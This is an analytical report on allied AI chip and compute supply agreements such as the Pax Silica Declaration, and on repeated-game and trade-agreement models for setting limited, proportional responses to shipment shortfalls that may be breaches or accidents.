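# Proportional responses in allied AI chip and compute agreements when compliance is hard to observe

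## Allied chip and compute agreements, and why a breach is hard to recognise

Allied chip and compute agreements are commitments between friendly governments to maintain the cross-border supply of AI chips, the machines and materials for making them, the data centres that house them, and the AI models that run there. "Compute" means computing capacity. A few of these commitments are legally binding, and many are joint statements with no legal force. This report calls both *supply agreements*. No government can produce everything at home, so each relies on the others. When a delivery falls short, none can look inside another's ministries and factories to learn why.

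When a delivery falls short, the receiving partner has to decide whether to treat the shortfall as a breach and, if so, what to withhold in return. A weak response may invite more breaches, but a harsh response to something that was not a breach may start a quarrel between allies that can lead to a *cutoff*, a complete stop to supply with no stated end. The partner needs a response, limited in size and duration, that deters real breaches without being too severe if no breach occurred.

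### Who depends on whom

These agreements centre on accelerators, the chips that perform the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, the leading designer, is an American company, so allied data centres depend on the United States for chip design. Nvidia has no plants to make these chips and relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to fabricate them. TSMC prints its finest circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Accelerators also need fast memory stacked beside them, which comes largely from South Korea, where SK Hynix is a main supplier. Japanese firms make much of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires.

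Finished accelerators go into data centres, which need sites, capital and a great deal of electricity. The United Arab Emirates offers all three to American companies, and needs American export licences for the chips. The last layer is the models, which users reach over the internet. If a ministry in London or Seoul builds its work on an American model, the supplier can end its access in an afternoon. A US order in June 2026 concerned access to Anthropic's models.

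South Korea needs American chip designs and Dutch machines, while American designers need Korean memory. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, the equipment for making chips and the ports that ship them may all be in different countries. This makes compliance harder to judge, because a shortage that begins in one country can cause a late delivery by another that did nothing wrong.

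### What the governments have signed

The United States had been building arrangements of this kind for years before it gave them a common name in the Pax Silica Declaration of 12 December 2025. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, traces them through the "Chip 4" alliance, mining agreements with Australia, Argentina and Japan, aligned export controls with the Netherlands and Japan, and industrial pacts with Taiwan and South Korea. The Australian Department of Industry, in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), lists seven signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

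Membership of Pax Silica grew quickly. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and Helberg discussed their accession at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In late June the State Department named ten more signatories (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands, Germany and Greece were among those that joined that month (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026), and the Commission signed for the EU itself (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to a timeline by ITIF, another Washington think tank (*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*). A separate statement on AI opportunity, which favours growth over strict regulation, had 35.

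The signatories promised very little that a partner could measure. The text consists of things they "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". The closest it comes to promising supply is the sentence "we will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", which goes on to mention the full stack of AI technology but commits the signatories only to try. The text contains no quantities, delivery dates or list of goods. It also has no clause on disputes, exceptions or retaliation, so a signatory that believes another has let it down has no body to complain to, no agreed grounds for excusing the other, and no limit on how it may respond.

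The signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market policies and practices. In the version NE Global printed in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, these are the practices "of third countries", which directs the clause at outsiders. The Australian text and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* omit those three words, so a signatory could perhaps invoke the clause against a fellow signatory, say over a subsidy. It would still have no procedure to follow and no measure of what is appropriate.

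The second text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026. They were the original seven together with India, Qatar and the UAE. The Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out its contents at some length, following the State Department's release. The signatories agree on two classes of asset that need protection. The first is sensitive technologies, which take in software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capability as well as goods. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They call for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies and declare that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They also propose five working groups, on

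- policy frameworks that favour innovation,
- the adoption of advanced AI (the declaration's term is "Super Intelligence") in key economic sectors,
- supply chain cooperation across the technology stack,
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs,
- security and resilience.

The declaration is more definite than the 2025 text, mainly about what to guard, but hardly more definite about what the partners owe one another. Radar Digital, in *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), described it as political cooperation without the obligations of a treaty. 观察者网 likewise found no common control list and no binding system of export limits. None of the published accounts mentions a dispute procedure, a set of exceptions or a rule on retaliation. The working groups could still add any of these, since the declaration leaves its implementation open, as Bureaucracy Times noted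 in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

Some countries that the chip supply chain depends on also did not sign on 15 November, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML builds its machines. Three days earlier, Euronews had run the headline *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). According to 观察者网, some EU members feared that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate technology, although Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were due to sign within days.

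Bean supports Pax Silica in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but lists critics' complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In disputes over a breach, the lack of legal force matters less than the lack of definition, because governments retaliate over broken political promises as well as broken treaties. When a promise is vague, both sides can sincerely believe they are in the right.

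### A shipment that falls short

Suppose two allies go further than the declarations and commit to a specific number. Country A, which has chip plants, agrees to ship 100,000 accelerators to country B every quarter. B, which makes the chemicals that A's plants use, agrees to keep supplying them. In one quarter, B's customs officers count 80,000 accelerators.

The missing 20,000 chips have at least three possible explanations. A may have committed a *deliberate breach*, for instance by steering the chips to its own companies during a shortage or holding them back to gain leverage in another dispute. It may have used a *permitted exception*, if the agreement lets it delay exports while it reviews a buyer's security or keep chips at home in a declared emergency. Or an *accident* may have caused the shortfall, such as a production problem at a memory supplier in a third country, an earthquake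 that stopped a plant, or a ship that docked two days after the quarter closed.

Large disruptions outside a supplier's control do happen. In 2026 shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for weeks, which was relevant to the June summit described in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Qatar sends much of the world's helium through that strait, and chip plants use helium. A plant that ran short would have shipped fewer chips, and its customers abroad would have seen the smaller shipments but not the reason for them.

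B sees the same delivery figure under all three explanations. The evidence that would distinguish them is in A's licensing office or in private companies' order books. Governments sign these agreements but companies fill the orders, so even a deliberate diversion may be a commercial decision that A's ministers learned of late or never. Because A also has a strong incentive to describe a breach as an accident, B can give A's explanation only limited weight, even when it is true. A *misread defection* occurs when B mistakes an accident, a delay or a permitted exception for a deliberate breach.

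Better tracking would help with part of this. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification platform, the "Silicon Highway", which would start in Panama and compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. The department proposed up to $50 million for it, though Bureaucracy Times could not confirm in November that anyone had won the award. The platform could show that a container went missing or changed its destination, but not why a factory filled fewer containers.

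### The prisoner's dilemma

An ally may be tempted to break a promise from which it benefits. The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the story that the mathematician Albert Tucker gave the model in 1950, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

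In the supply agreement, each country chooses whether to keep its promise or breach it. Each outcome gives each country a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for that country. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A breaches** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

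If both deliver, each gets a payoff of 3. If A diverts accelerators but B's chemicals still arrive, A has both and gets 5, while B gets 0. If both hold back, each keeps its own goods but lacks the other's, and gets 1.

If B delivers, A gets 3 by delivering and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by delivering and 1 by breaching. A does better by breaching in both cases, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore breach and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by delivering.

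These payoffs may not describe allies. A payoff should include everything a government cares about, so a government that values the alliance highly enough would rate the outcome of cheating a friend below 3, and the dilemma would disappear. This objection is more plausible for a total cutoff, which nobody could mistake for anything else, than for withholding a fifth of a shipment in a quarter when chips are scarce, which does the alliance little harm if the partner takes it for an accident. The payoffs are also the same for both sides, but a country that buys all its accelerators from one ally stands to lose more than the ally does.

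### Why repetition helps

The argument for breaching assumes a single encounter, but A and B meet again every quarter, and what A does now can affect what B does next. By breaching while B delivers, A gains 2 (5 instead of 3). If B then stops cooperating and both end up in the bottom right of the table, A loses 2 (1 instead of 3) each quarter this lasts. The prospect of these losses can outweigh the initial gain.

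Whether the lost cooperation outweighs the gain from a breach depends on how much later quarters count. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 2 next quarter weighs 1.8 today, and the same loss a quarter later weighs 1.62. Together they weigh 3.42, well above the gain of 2. With δ = 0.3, the same losses weigh 0.6 and 0.18, and the total would stay below 0.86 even if cooperation never returned, so a government that impatient would breach.

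δ depends on both patience and the chance that the relationship lasts. If A gives next quarter's benefits a weight of 0.98 but sees only a 90% chance that the agreement will survive until then, its effective δ is about 0.88. An election that may bring in a hostile government, or a plan to build the partner's product at home, lowers δ even if both sides remain as patient as before. A known final date does more damage. Both sides breach in the last quarter because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the quarter before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first.

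Slow discovery also weakens the deterrent. If B needs four quarters to notice what A is doing, then at δ = 0.9 A collects extra gains worth about 6.9 in the meantime, instead of 2, and the first quarter of lost cooperation lowers A's discounted payoff by only 1.3.

### False alarms and missed breaches

In the textbook repeated game, each side sees what the other chose. Here B sees only that 80,000 crates arrived. A *compliance signal* is any observation from which one partner infers whether the other is keeping the agreement. It can suggest a breach that did not happen or miss one that did. Suppose B treats any delivery below 90,000 crates as a sign of breach. The *false alarm rate*, p, is the probability that the signal points to a breach when A kept the agreement. The *detection rate*, d, is the probability that it points to a breach when A broke the agreement. The two rates need not add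 up to 1, because they apply to different situations.

Changing the test moves p and d in the same direction. If B treats deliveries below 95,000 as suspicious, it will catch more small diversions but also wrongly accuse A more often when ships are late. If B waits until deliveries fall below 70,000, it will seldom accuse A wrongly, but A can safely keep back a quarter of every shipment. Only better information, such as access to A's production records, can lower p and raise d at the same time.

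Suppose that p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, figures chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured in real inspections, and that A breaches in 10 quarters out of 100. The test catches 8 of those breaches. It also raises 9 false alarms in the 90 honest quarters, so more than half of the 17 alarms are false. An alarm is even more likely to be false if A breaches less often. If A breaches in only 2 quarters out of 100, about one alarm in seven is genuine.

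An ally that never breaches will still eventually appear to have done so. If accidents are independent and cause a false alarm with probability p = 0.1 each quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% over a year and 72% over three years.

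## Repeated-game theory: how severely to punish on uncertain evidence

Even honest partners will eventually face a false alarm, so allies need to agree beforehand on how they will respond to alarms. Repeated-game theory treats this as designing a rule that links each signal to a response, so that neither side gains by breaching and honest partners lose as little as possible to false alarms. The most familiar rule, answering in kind, works badly when there are errors.

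### Tit-for-tat and one late shipment

A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first period and then copies the partner's previous move. The strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which players made no mistakes. Suppose that A and B both use it, and a storm delays A's accelerators in the second quarter.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
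|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | delivers | falls short by accident | delivers | withholds | delivers |
| **B** | delivers | delivers | withholds | delivers | withholds |

In quarter 3, B copies A's shortfall while A copies B's delivery. In quarter 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping each quarter until another error occurs. Each side's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 instead of 3. A second error may restore normal trade, or it may leave both sides withholding, with a payoff of 1 each, until a third error ends this.

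To find the long-run result, let e be the chance that in any quarter a country does the opposite of what it intended, and let x be the share of quarters in which it delivers. A country delivers in two cases: its partner delivered last quarter and nothing went wrong, or its partner withheld and an error reversed the retaliation. So in the long run

x = x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e.

This simplifies to 2ex = e, so x = 1/2 for any e above zero. All four combinations of delivering and withholding become equally common, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

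The error rate still determines how fast cooperation decays. If both countries start by cooperating, the chance that a country delivers in quarter n is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2e)ⁿ. With e = 5%, that is 83% after one year and 56% after five. With e = 1%, it is 83% even after five years, so in a short agreement with rare errors, the chance of delivery stays well above the 50% limit.

The 50% figure also depends on errors happening in both directions, which is doubtful for chips because a ministry that means to withhold a shipment hardly ever sends it by accident. If the only errors are failed deliveries, nothing gets the two sides delivering again once both are withholding, and long-run cooperation falls to zero.

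### Generosity and contrition

One repair is to overlook some breaches. A player using *generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after a cooperative move, and after a defection still cooperates with probability g. A country then intends to deliver with probability x + (1 − x)g, which equals g + (1 − g)x. Errors reverse the intention with probability e, so

x = e + (1 − 2e)[g + (1 − g)x],

and solving for x gives

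x = [e + (1 − 2e)g] / [1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − g)].

With e = 5% and g = 1/3, the long-run cooperation rate is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. If only deliveries can go wrong, the rate is 86.4% with the same generosity and zero under plain tit-for-tat.

If B is too generous, A gains by cheating. A gains 2 by breaching for one quarter. B then retaliates with probability 1 − g, in which case A, having resumed deliveries, gets 0 instead of 3. A has no net gain from the breach as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g must not exceed 1/3. Molander found that a player can be somewhat generous without being exploited, and 1/3 is the limit for these payoffs when players do not discount the future. At δ = 0.95 the limit drops to about 0.30, and errors lower it somewhat further. The figure of 87.5% is therefore slightly too high. At g = 1/4 long-run cooperation is about 85%.

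The formula also assumes that mistakes are *implementation errors*, where a player's action goes wrong, as when a storm stops a shipment. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) distinguishes these from *perception errors*, where the action is right but the partner misreads it, as when customs miscounts a delivery. If all the errors are perception errors, with the same e and g, cooperation is higher, at 91.7%, because no shipment goes missing by accident and the only failures to deliver are retaliations.

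The distinction matters more for a different repair, contrition. A player using *contrite tit-for-tat* who has defected by mistake accepts the partner's retaliation without retaliating in turn. After the storm, B withholds in quarter 3, A delivers anyway in quarter 4, and trade is back to normal after one retaliation. This works only if A knows that it fell short. If B miscounted a full shipment, A takes B's retaliation for an unprovoked breach and retaliates, and the alternation begins again.

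Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these repairs in tournaments, simulations of evolving populations and theoretical analysis, modelling noise as implementation errors. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster when the other players had adapted. This would favour allies admitting accidental shortfalls and accepting a limited response without retaliating, at least where the supplier knows what went wrong.

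Under another strategy, Pavlov, a party changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. After A's accident, two Pavlov players both withhold for one quarter and then both resume. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this recovery is too quick to deter deliberate breaches. A party that breaches for one quarter gains 2 immediately and loses 2 the next quarter, so it comes out ahead if it discounts the future at all.

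### A punishment when nobody has cheated

These strategies mostly respond to one bad quarter with one quarter of punishment. Research on cartels examines how long punishment should last when nobody can see what the others did. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so when the price drops, it cannot tell whether a rival overproduced or customers bought less.

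The firms in the model use a *trigger strategy*. They agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, every firm reverts to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, whatever prices do in the meantime, then resumes restricted output. The equivalent in a supply agreement is a *punishment phase*, a period in which the parties fully or partly withdraw cooperation after a bad signal. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the added expected loss from a price war outweighs the added profit.

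In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they excused low prices on the ground that nobody had cheated, firms could overproduce without being punished and would start to do so. Maintaining the threat therefore means repeatedly punishing firms that have not cheated. Likewise, a government that promised always to forgive an innocent-looking shortfall would give up its deterrent.

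In the model, temporary breakdowns such as recurrent price wars are part of a working cartel, though economists had taken them as evidence that cartels were collapsing. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions quite well. In a numerical example close to the estimates for that industry, a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year.

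The paper fixes the length of the price war for simplicity, but notes that firms could let it depend on how far the price had fallen below the trigger. It also finds that the most profitable cartel of this kind produces more than a monopoly would, giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Similarly, an agreement could ask A for 90,000 accelerators instead of 100,000, which would leave A less to gain from a breach.

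The model fits allies imperfectly. Its firms cannot punish a single suspect because any price war hurts them all, whereas B can stop supplying chemicals to A while still supplying everyone else. The model also assumes a stable industry and a signal that all the firms see.

### The smallest loss that deters

To work out how much a breaching partner must lose, let G be the one-period gain from a breach, which is 5 − 3 = 2 in the payoff table used so far. Let L be the partner's loss from a punishment phase, compared with continued cooperation and valued at the start of the phase.

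1. A breach this quarter brings a gain of G.
2. It raises the probability of an alarm from p to d, so it adds d − p to the chance of punishment.
3. The punishment starts next quarter, so its expected cost today is δ(d − p)L.
4. The breach does not pay if δ(d − p)L is at least G.

The smallest sufficient loss is therefore

L = G / [δ(d − p)].

The necessary loss grows with the temptation and shrinks as the signal improves. If the signal fires as often for honest partners as for cheats, d − p is zero and no punishment deters. The formula does not include the victim's harm. The punishment has to match the breaching party's gain, scaled up for the chance of escaping notice, so a response limited to the victim's loss can be too small or too large.

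Now take δ = 0.95, p = 5% and d = 60%. The smallest sufficient loss is 2/(0.95 × 0.55), or about 3.83. Suppose that after each alarm both sides withhold for T quarters, getting 1 each, and then resume. Let V be the discounted total of what cooperation yields above 1 per quarter. Cooperation yields 2 this quarter. With probability 1 − p it continues, and with probability p it returns only after T quarters:

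V = 2 + δ(1 − p)V + δp(δᵀV), so V = 2 / [1 − δ(1 − p) − p·δᵀ⁺¹].

*Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lectures by Manea (2016), includes the same formula in different notation in its account of Green and Porter's model. The loss from a punishment phase is V(1 − δᵀ). For T = 2 it is about 3.57, less than the 3.83 needed. For T = 3 it is about 5.02, which is enough, and the average payoff per quarter is 1 + (1 − δ)V, or 2.76 out of a possible 3.

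Permanent punishment inflicts a loss of 20.5, more than five times what deterrence requires, and lowers the average payoff to 2.03. The extra severity doesn't reduce breaches here, because the partners are already deterred. It only increases the loss from each false alarm, and with p = 5% the first false alarm occurs after five years on average.

### Better evidence or a longer punishment

The partners can also change what counts as an alarm. Suppose they have two independent signals, such as customs counts and an inspector's report, each with p = 5% and d = 60%. If they respond only when both signals raise an alarm, p falls to 0.25% and d to 36%. If they respond when either does, p rises to 9.75% and d to 84%. The table gives the shortest punishment that deters under each rule, with permanent punishment for comparison.

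| Trigger | p | d | Loss needed | Punishment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two signals | 9.75% | 84% | 2.84 | 2 quarters | 2.69 |
| One signal | 5% | 60% | 3.83 | 3 quarters | 2.76 |
| Both of two signals | 0.25% | 36% | 5.89 | 4 quarters | 2.98 |
| One signal | 5% | 60% | 3.83 | permanent | 2.03 |

Requiring both signals means missing nearly two thirds of breaches, and it is still the best rule in the table. The reason lies in the cost of false alarms. If the partners could set the loss at exactly the necessary L, false alarms would cost honest partners δpL per quarter, which works out as

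pG/(d − p) = G/(d/p − 1).

The loss to honest partners depends on the ratio d/p, which is how many times likelier an alarm is after a breach than after compliance. Requiring two signals to agree, instead of acting on one, raises the ratio from 12 to 144 and reduces the loss from 0.18 to 0.01. Honest partners therefore lose less from a rare, slightly longer response to strong evidence than from a frequent, short response to weak evidence.

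Impatient governments have less room to require stronger evidence before punishing. With one signal, permanent punishment deters only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + d − 2p), or 0.67. When both signals must agree, the threshold rises to 0.74. A government with a δ below 0.74 would have to act on weaker evidence or go without a deterrent.

The three-quarter punishment does not depend on a precise value of δ, which matters because no government knows its ally's discount factor. With p = 5% and d = 60%, it deters cheating for any δ from about 0.81 up to 1, while a two-quarter punishment fails at every δ below 1. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies agreements that hold for all sufficiently high discount factors. It finds that simple rules with a clear margin can meet this requirement. More elaborate rules, in which players randomise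 to make cheating easier to detect, generally require players to know the discount factor exactly.

The figures in the table rest on several other assumptions, some of them generous.

- The alarm is public, so both sides start and stop the punishment together. If each sees only its own signal, they may disagree about whether a punishment is under way, a problem that models of trade agreements with an outside judge address.
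- The alarm covers the pair of countries. If each country's deliveries face their own 5% test, some alarm sounds in 9.75% of honest quarters, and the best average payoff with one signal per country is about 2.58.
- The two signals err independently. Customs counts and inspectors who both rely on the supplier's own paperwork will tend to be wrong together, and the second signal then adds little.
- p and d are known and constant. If d were really 30%, deterrence would take six quarters and the average payoff would be about 2.60.
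- A breach is a full one. A small diversion brings a smaller gain but is also harder to detect.
- The punishment ends on schedule, with no political anger left over and no search for other suppliers in the meantime.

The last assumption may be the least realistic. If a punishment phase leads a partner to build its own chip plants, and so lowers δ, a false alarm does more harm than the table shows.

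### What the general theorems prove

Trigger strategies are one family of rules, and a cleverer rule might do better. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a way to search all the rules, at least where players do not randomise, by reducing an endless game to a one-period problem with promised future payoffs. It calls a set of payoffs *self-generating* if each payoff in the set can arise from some action today together with promised future payoffs that depend on the signal and also belong to the set. Every payoff in a self-generating set can result from a stable agreement.

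They also proved that the promised future payoffs need only take extreme values, such as the best and the worst that any stable agreement can deliver (the "bang-bang" property). A rule that waits for strong evidence and then responds with full force can therefore do at least as well as any graded scale of responses.

This is in tension with proportional response, partly because, as the arithmetic above shows, punishment does the most good per false alarm when the partners reserve it for the most telling signals. But the theorem shows only that extreme responses are enough, and moderate ones may do as well. With one signal at p = 5%, the partners could reach 2.82 if every alarm triggered a lottery with about a 10.5% chance of ending cooperation for good. The three-quarter suspension yields 2.76. The limited response therefore gives up only 0.06 in theory, and few governments would risk an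 alliance on a lottery to gain that much.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, asked how much cooperation is possible at all. Folk theorems state that patient players can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Under conditions on the signal, the 1994 theorem extends this to players who see only imperfect public evidence. (One proof in the paper contained a mistake that Songzi Du discovered. The *Erratum* supplies a correct one, and the result stands.)

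The central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must not produce the same pattern of evidence as a deviation by the other. If this condition holds, the response can move value from the probable culprit to the probable victim, for example through extra shipments later. This destroys no value, so the partners' joint loss from false alarms can be very small.

If the evidence cannot show which party defected, any punishment has to hurt both. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the signal is either good or bad. Even very patient players stay below the efficient payoff, because bad signals keep arriving and each one leads to a punishment that destroys value. In their example, a bad signal has a 10% chance when both cooperate and a 20% chance when one defects. Because defection only doubles the chance of a bad signal, the loss from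 false alarms equals G, the gain from defecting.

Two allies who trade different goods meet the condition fairly easily, because a shortage of accelerators points to A and a shortage of chemicals points to B. Along a longer supply chain, a late accelerator may be the fault of any country that helped make it, so the delay alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Records that locate a delay at one stage are then more useful than an equally accurate count of finished chips. Naghizadeh and Liu's *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments* (2016) applies the 1994 theorem to agreements under which firms tell one another about security breaches. There, a body that publishes imperfect ratings of each firm's reports supplies the necessary signal.

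The theorems leave most of a negotiator's questions unanswered, and neither provides a rule that a ministry could write into an agreement. The 1994 result applies when players are patient enough, but it does not specify how patient a given pair of governments must be. It shows that good agreements are possible, but so are a great many bad ones, including permanent non-cooperation, and it gives no reason to expect the good ones. Both theorems also assume that everyone knows how likely each signal is after each action.

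More frequent checking does not necessarily help either. Manea describes a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce about partners who watch for occasional good news, such as a delivery. If they respond at ever shorter intervals, nearly every interval contains no news whether or not anyone is cheating, and in the limit they can sustain no cooperation. A partner that judged its ally by each day's arrivals would be in much the same position, which is an argument for letting evidence accumulate before acting on it.

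### Testing first, then punishing

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, March 2026) describes a strategy that bases punishment on accumulated evidence. Players agree on a pattern of behaviour, then test statistically, round after round, whether each of the others is following it. They cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that a player is complying, after which everyone punishes permanently.

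The paper offers two versions of the test. The *anytime* version keeps a running measure of the evidence against each player, and it remains valid no matter when the players check it. In a simplified test with the earlier figures, the score against A starts at 1. Each quarter with an alarm multiplies it by 12 (60% divided by 5%), and each quarter without one multiplies it by about 0.42 (40% divided by 95%). B punishes A only if the score reaches 20. If A is honest, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

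One alarm in the first quarter raises the score to 12, which is too low for B to act. If a second alarm follows in the next quarter, the score reaches 144 and B acts. If three clean quarters follow instead, the score falls back below 1. The experimental literature would call this rule *lenient*, because it lets the first bad signal pass, but not *forgiving*, because it never returns to cooperation after punishing. The cap applies to the entire life of the agreement, however long, whereas the one-signal rule eventually leads to a false punishment.

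A partner could exploit this simplified test by behaving well for years and then cheating, because a long good record makes the test slow to react. Ten clean quarters bring the score down to about 0.0002, and it then takes five alarms in a row to reach 20. Capitaine and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own, more refined anytime test, but it covers only *stationary* deviations, in which a player cheats in the same way from the start.

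The *batch* version divides time into blocks and tests each block separately, so a good record in earlier blocks does not offset later cheating. It deters cheating of any pattern. Its threats also remain credible at nearly every point the game is likely to reach, which the anytime version does not guarantee. But it does not cap the risk of false punishment over the whole agreement. If each yearly block carried a 1% risk of wrongly punishing an honest partner, the risk over twenty years would be about 18%. Capitaine and colleagues present this as a choice between statistical soundness and robustness to strategic behaviour.

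Patience matters because detection takes time. With the payoffs used here, δ = 0.95 and a 5% cap on false punishment, the condition for the anytime version requires a test that catches any sizeable breach within about twelve quarters on average. Detection this slow can deter cheating only because the punishment is permanent. Even then, deterrence is approximate, since small breaches may go unpunished and a player may still gain slightly by cheating.

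Players in their model also have better evidence than allies do, because they see one another's actions correctly, though not the randomised policy behind them. The closest parallel in chip trade is a promise to approve, say, nine in ten export licence applications, where the partner sees each decision and has to infer the policy. A short delivery is different because the partner cannot be sure what the supplier did. The same kind of test could still work if the partners knew how often accidents happen to an honest supplier, but they would have to agree on that figure first.

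Permanent punishment is the harder feature to carry over. A 5% chance of wrongly ending an agreement for good may be acceptable in a model, but between allies permanent punishment would amount to a cutoff. A natural change would be to keep the test and replace permanent punishment with a suspension of a few quarters, after which the score returns to 1. The cap would then apply to each run of the test instead of the whole agreement, so false punishments would recur, though they would be rare and short. A temporary punishment is also a weaker threat, so the test would have to detect breaches much sooner than in twelve quarters. Capitaine and colleagues do not prove any results for this variant, but the formula for L gives a first estimate of how long the suspension would have to last.

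## Models of trade agreements: outside judges, escape clauses and limited retaliation

The punishment rules so far mostly assume that both partners see the same signs of possible cheating, but in chip trade they often will not. Only B's ministry sees the customs counts and company complaints, so A cannot tell whether B really believes that A cheated. Economists have studied this problem in trade agreements, as well as when a partner may break its promise for a good reason. Their models concern tariffs, which are taxes on imports, so not all of their results apply to a country that stops exporting chips.

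### Why private evidence limits punishment

*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) models two identical countries that each import one good from the other. A government can protect its producers openly with a tariff, or secretly, for example through an informal mix of a consumption tax and a production subsidy. Random shifts in demand and supply also affect trade, so a government whose exports fall cannot be sure that its partner cheated. Its evidence is a *private signal*, which its partner does not see, unlike a *public signal*, which both see.

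Suppose each government punishes the other whenever its own evidence looks bad enough. It openly imposes the tariff that suits it best, which starts a tariff war of fixed length. Both governments can see that tariff, so they never disagree about whether punishment has begun.

Nobody can check B's evidence, so B must have no reason to invent evidence or to ignore it. B gains at first from starting a punishment, because its tariff takes effect while A is still cooperating. (A large importer can gain from a tariff, since foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers and the treasury collects the tax.) B then loses from the trade war that follows. If the war is too short, B gains by starting one with no evidence, and if it is too long, B does better to ignore evidence of a real breach. B acts honestly only if the initial gain equals the later loss, and this condition determines how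 long the war lasts.

The limit is tight with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose B receives a bad signal and openly stops shipping chemicals while A's accelerators are still arriving.

| | B withholds, A delivers | Both withhold | Both deliver again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B's payoff** | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **A's payoff** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

B gains 2 in the first quarter, so it must lose 2 in present value from the mutual withholding that follows, which takes a little more than one quarter at δ = 0.95. A loses 3 in the first quarter and 2 afterwards, or 5 in all. This is enough when p = 5% and d = 60%, since the formula for L then requires a loss of 3.83. If d were 30%, A would have to lose 8.4. B could not credibly threaten that much, because it would keep quiet about what it had seen rather than enter a longer period of mutual withholding.

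In Park's model, governments that rely on private evidence should also tolerate a little cheating to make tariff wars rarer, much as Green and Porter's cartel gives up some profit. A small rise in hidden barriers does almost no harm when those barriers are close to zero. Park's example is the American "Special 301" procedure on intellectual property, which reserves the threat of sanctions for the worst offenders and puts others on a watch list.

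Cooperation fails entirely in two cases. If A can answer B's tariff almost at once, B gains nothing initially from imposing it, so B has no reason to act on its evidence, however long the tariff war would last. The same happens if B is so small that its tariff does not move world prices.

### What an outside judge adds

Park then adds a third-party judge, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels hear trade disputes between governments. The judge receives the same evidence as the two governments and tells each of them whether to punish. The model leaves out the advantage a judge could have from pooling what the two sides know, so the judge helps only because it gains nothing from a false finding. Once the judge's ruling triggers the punishment, the partners can choose a trade war of any length, rather than exactly the length that keeps B honest.

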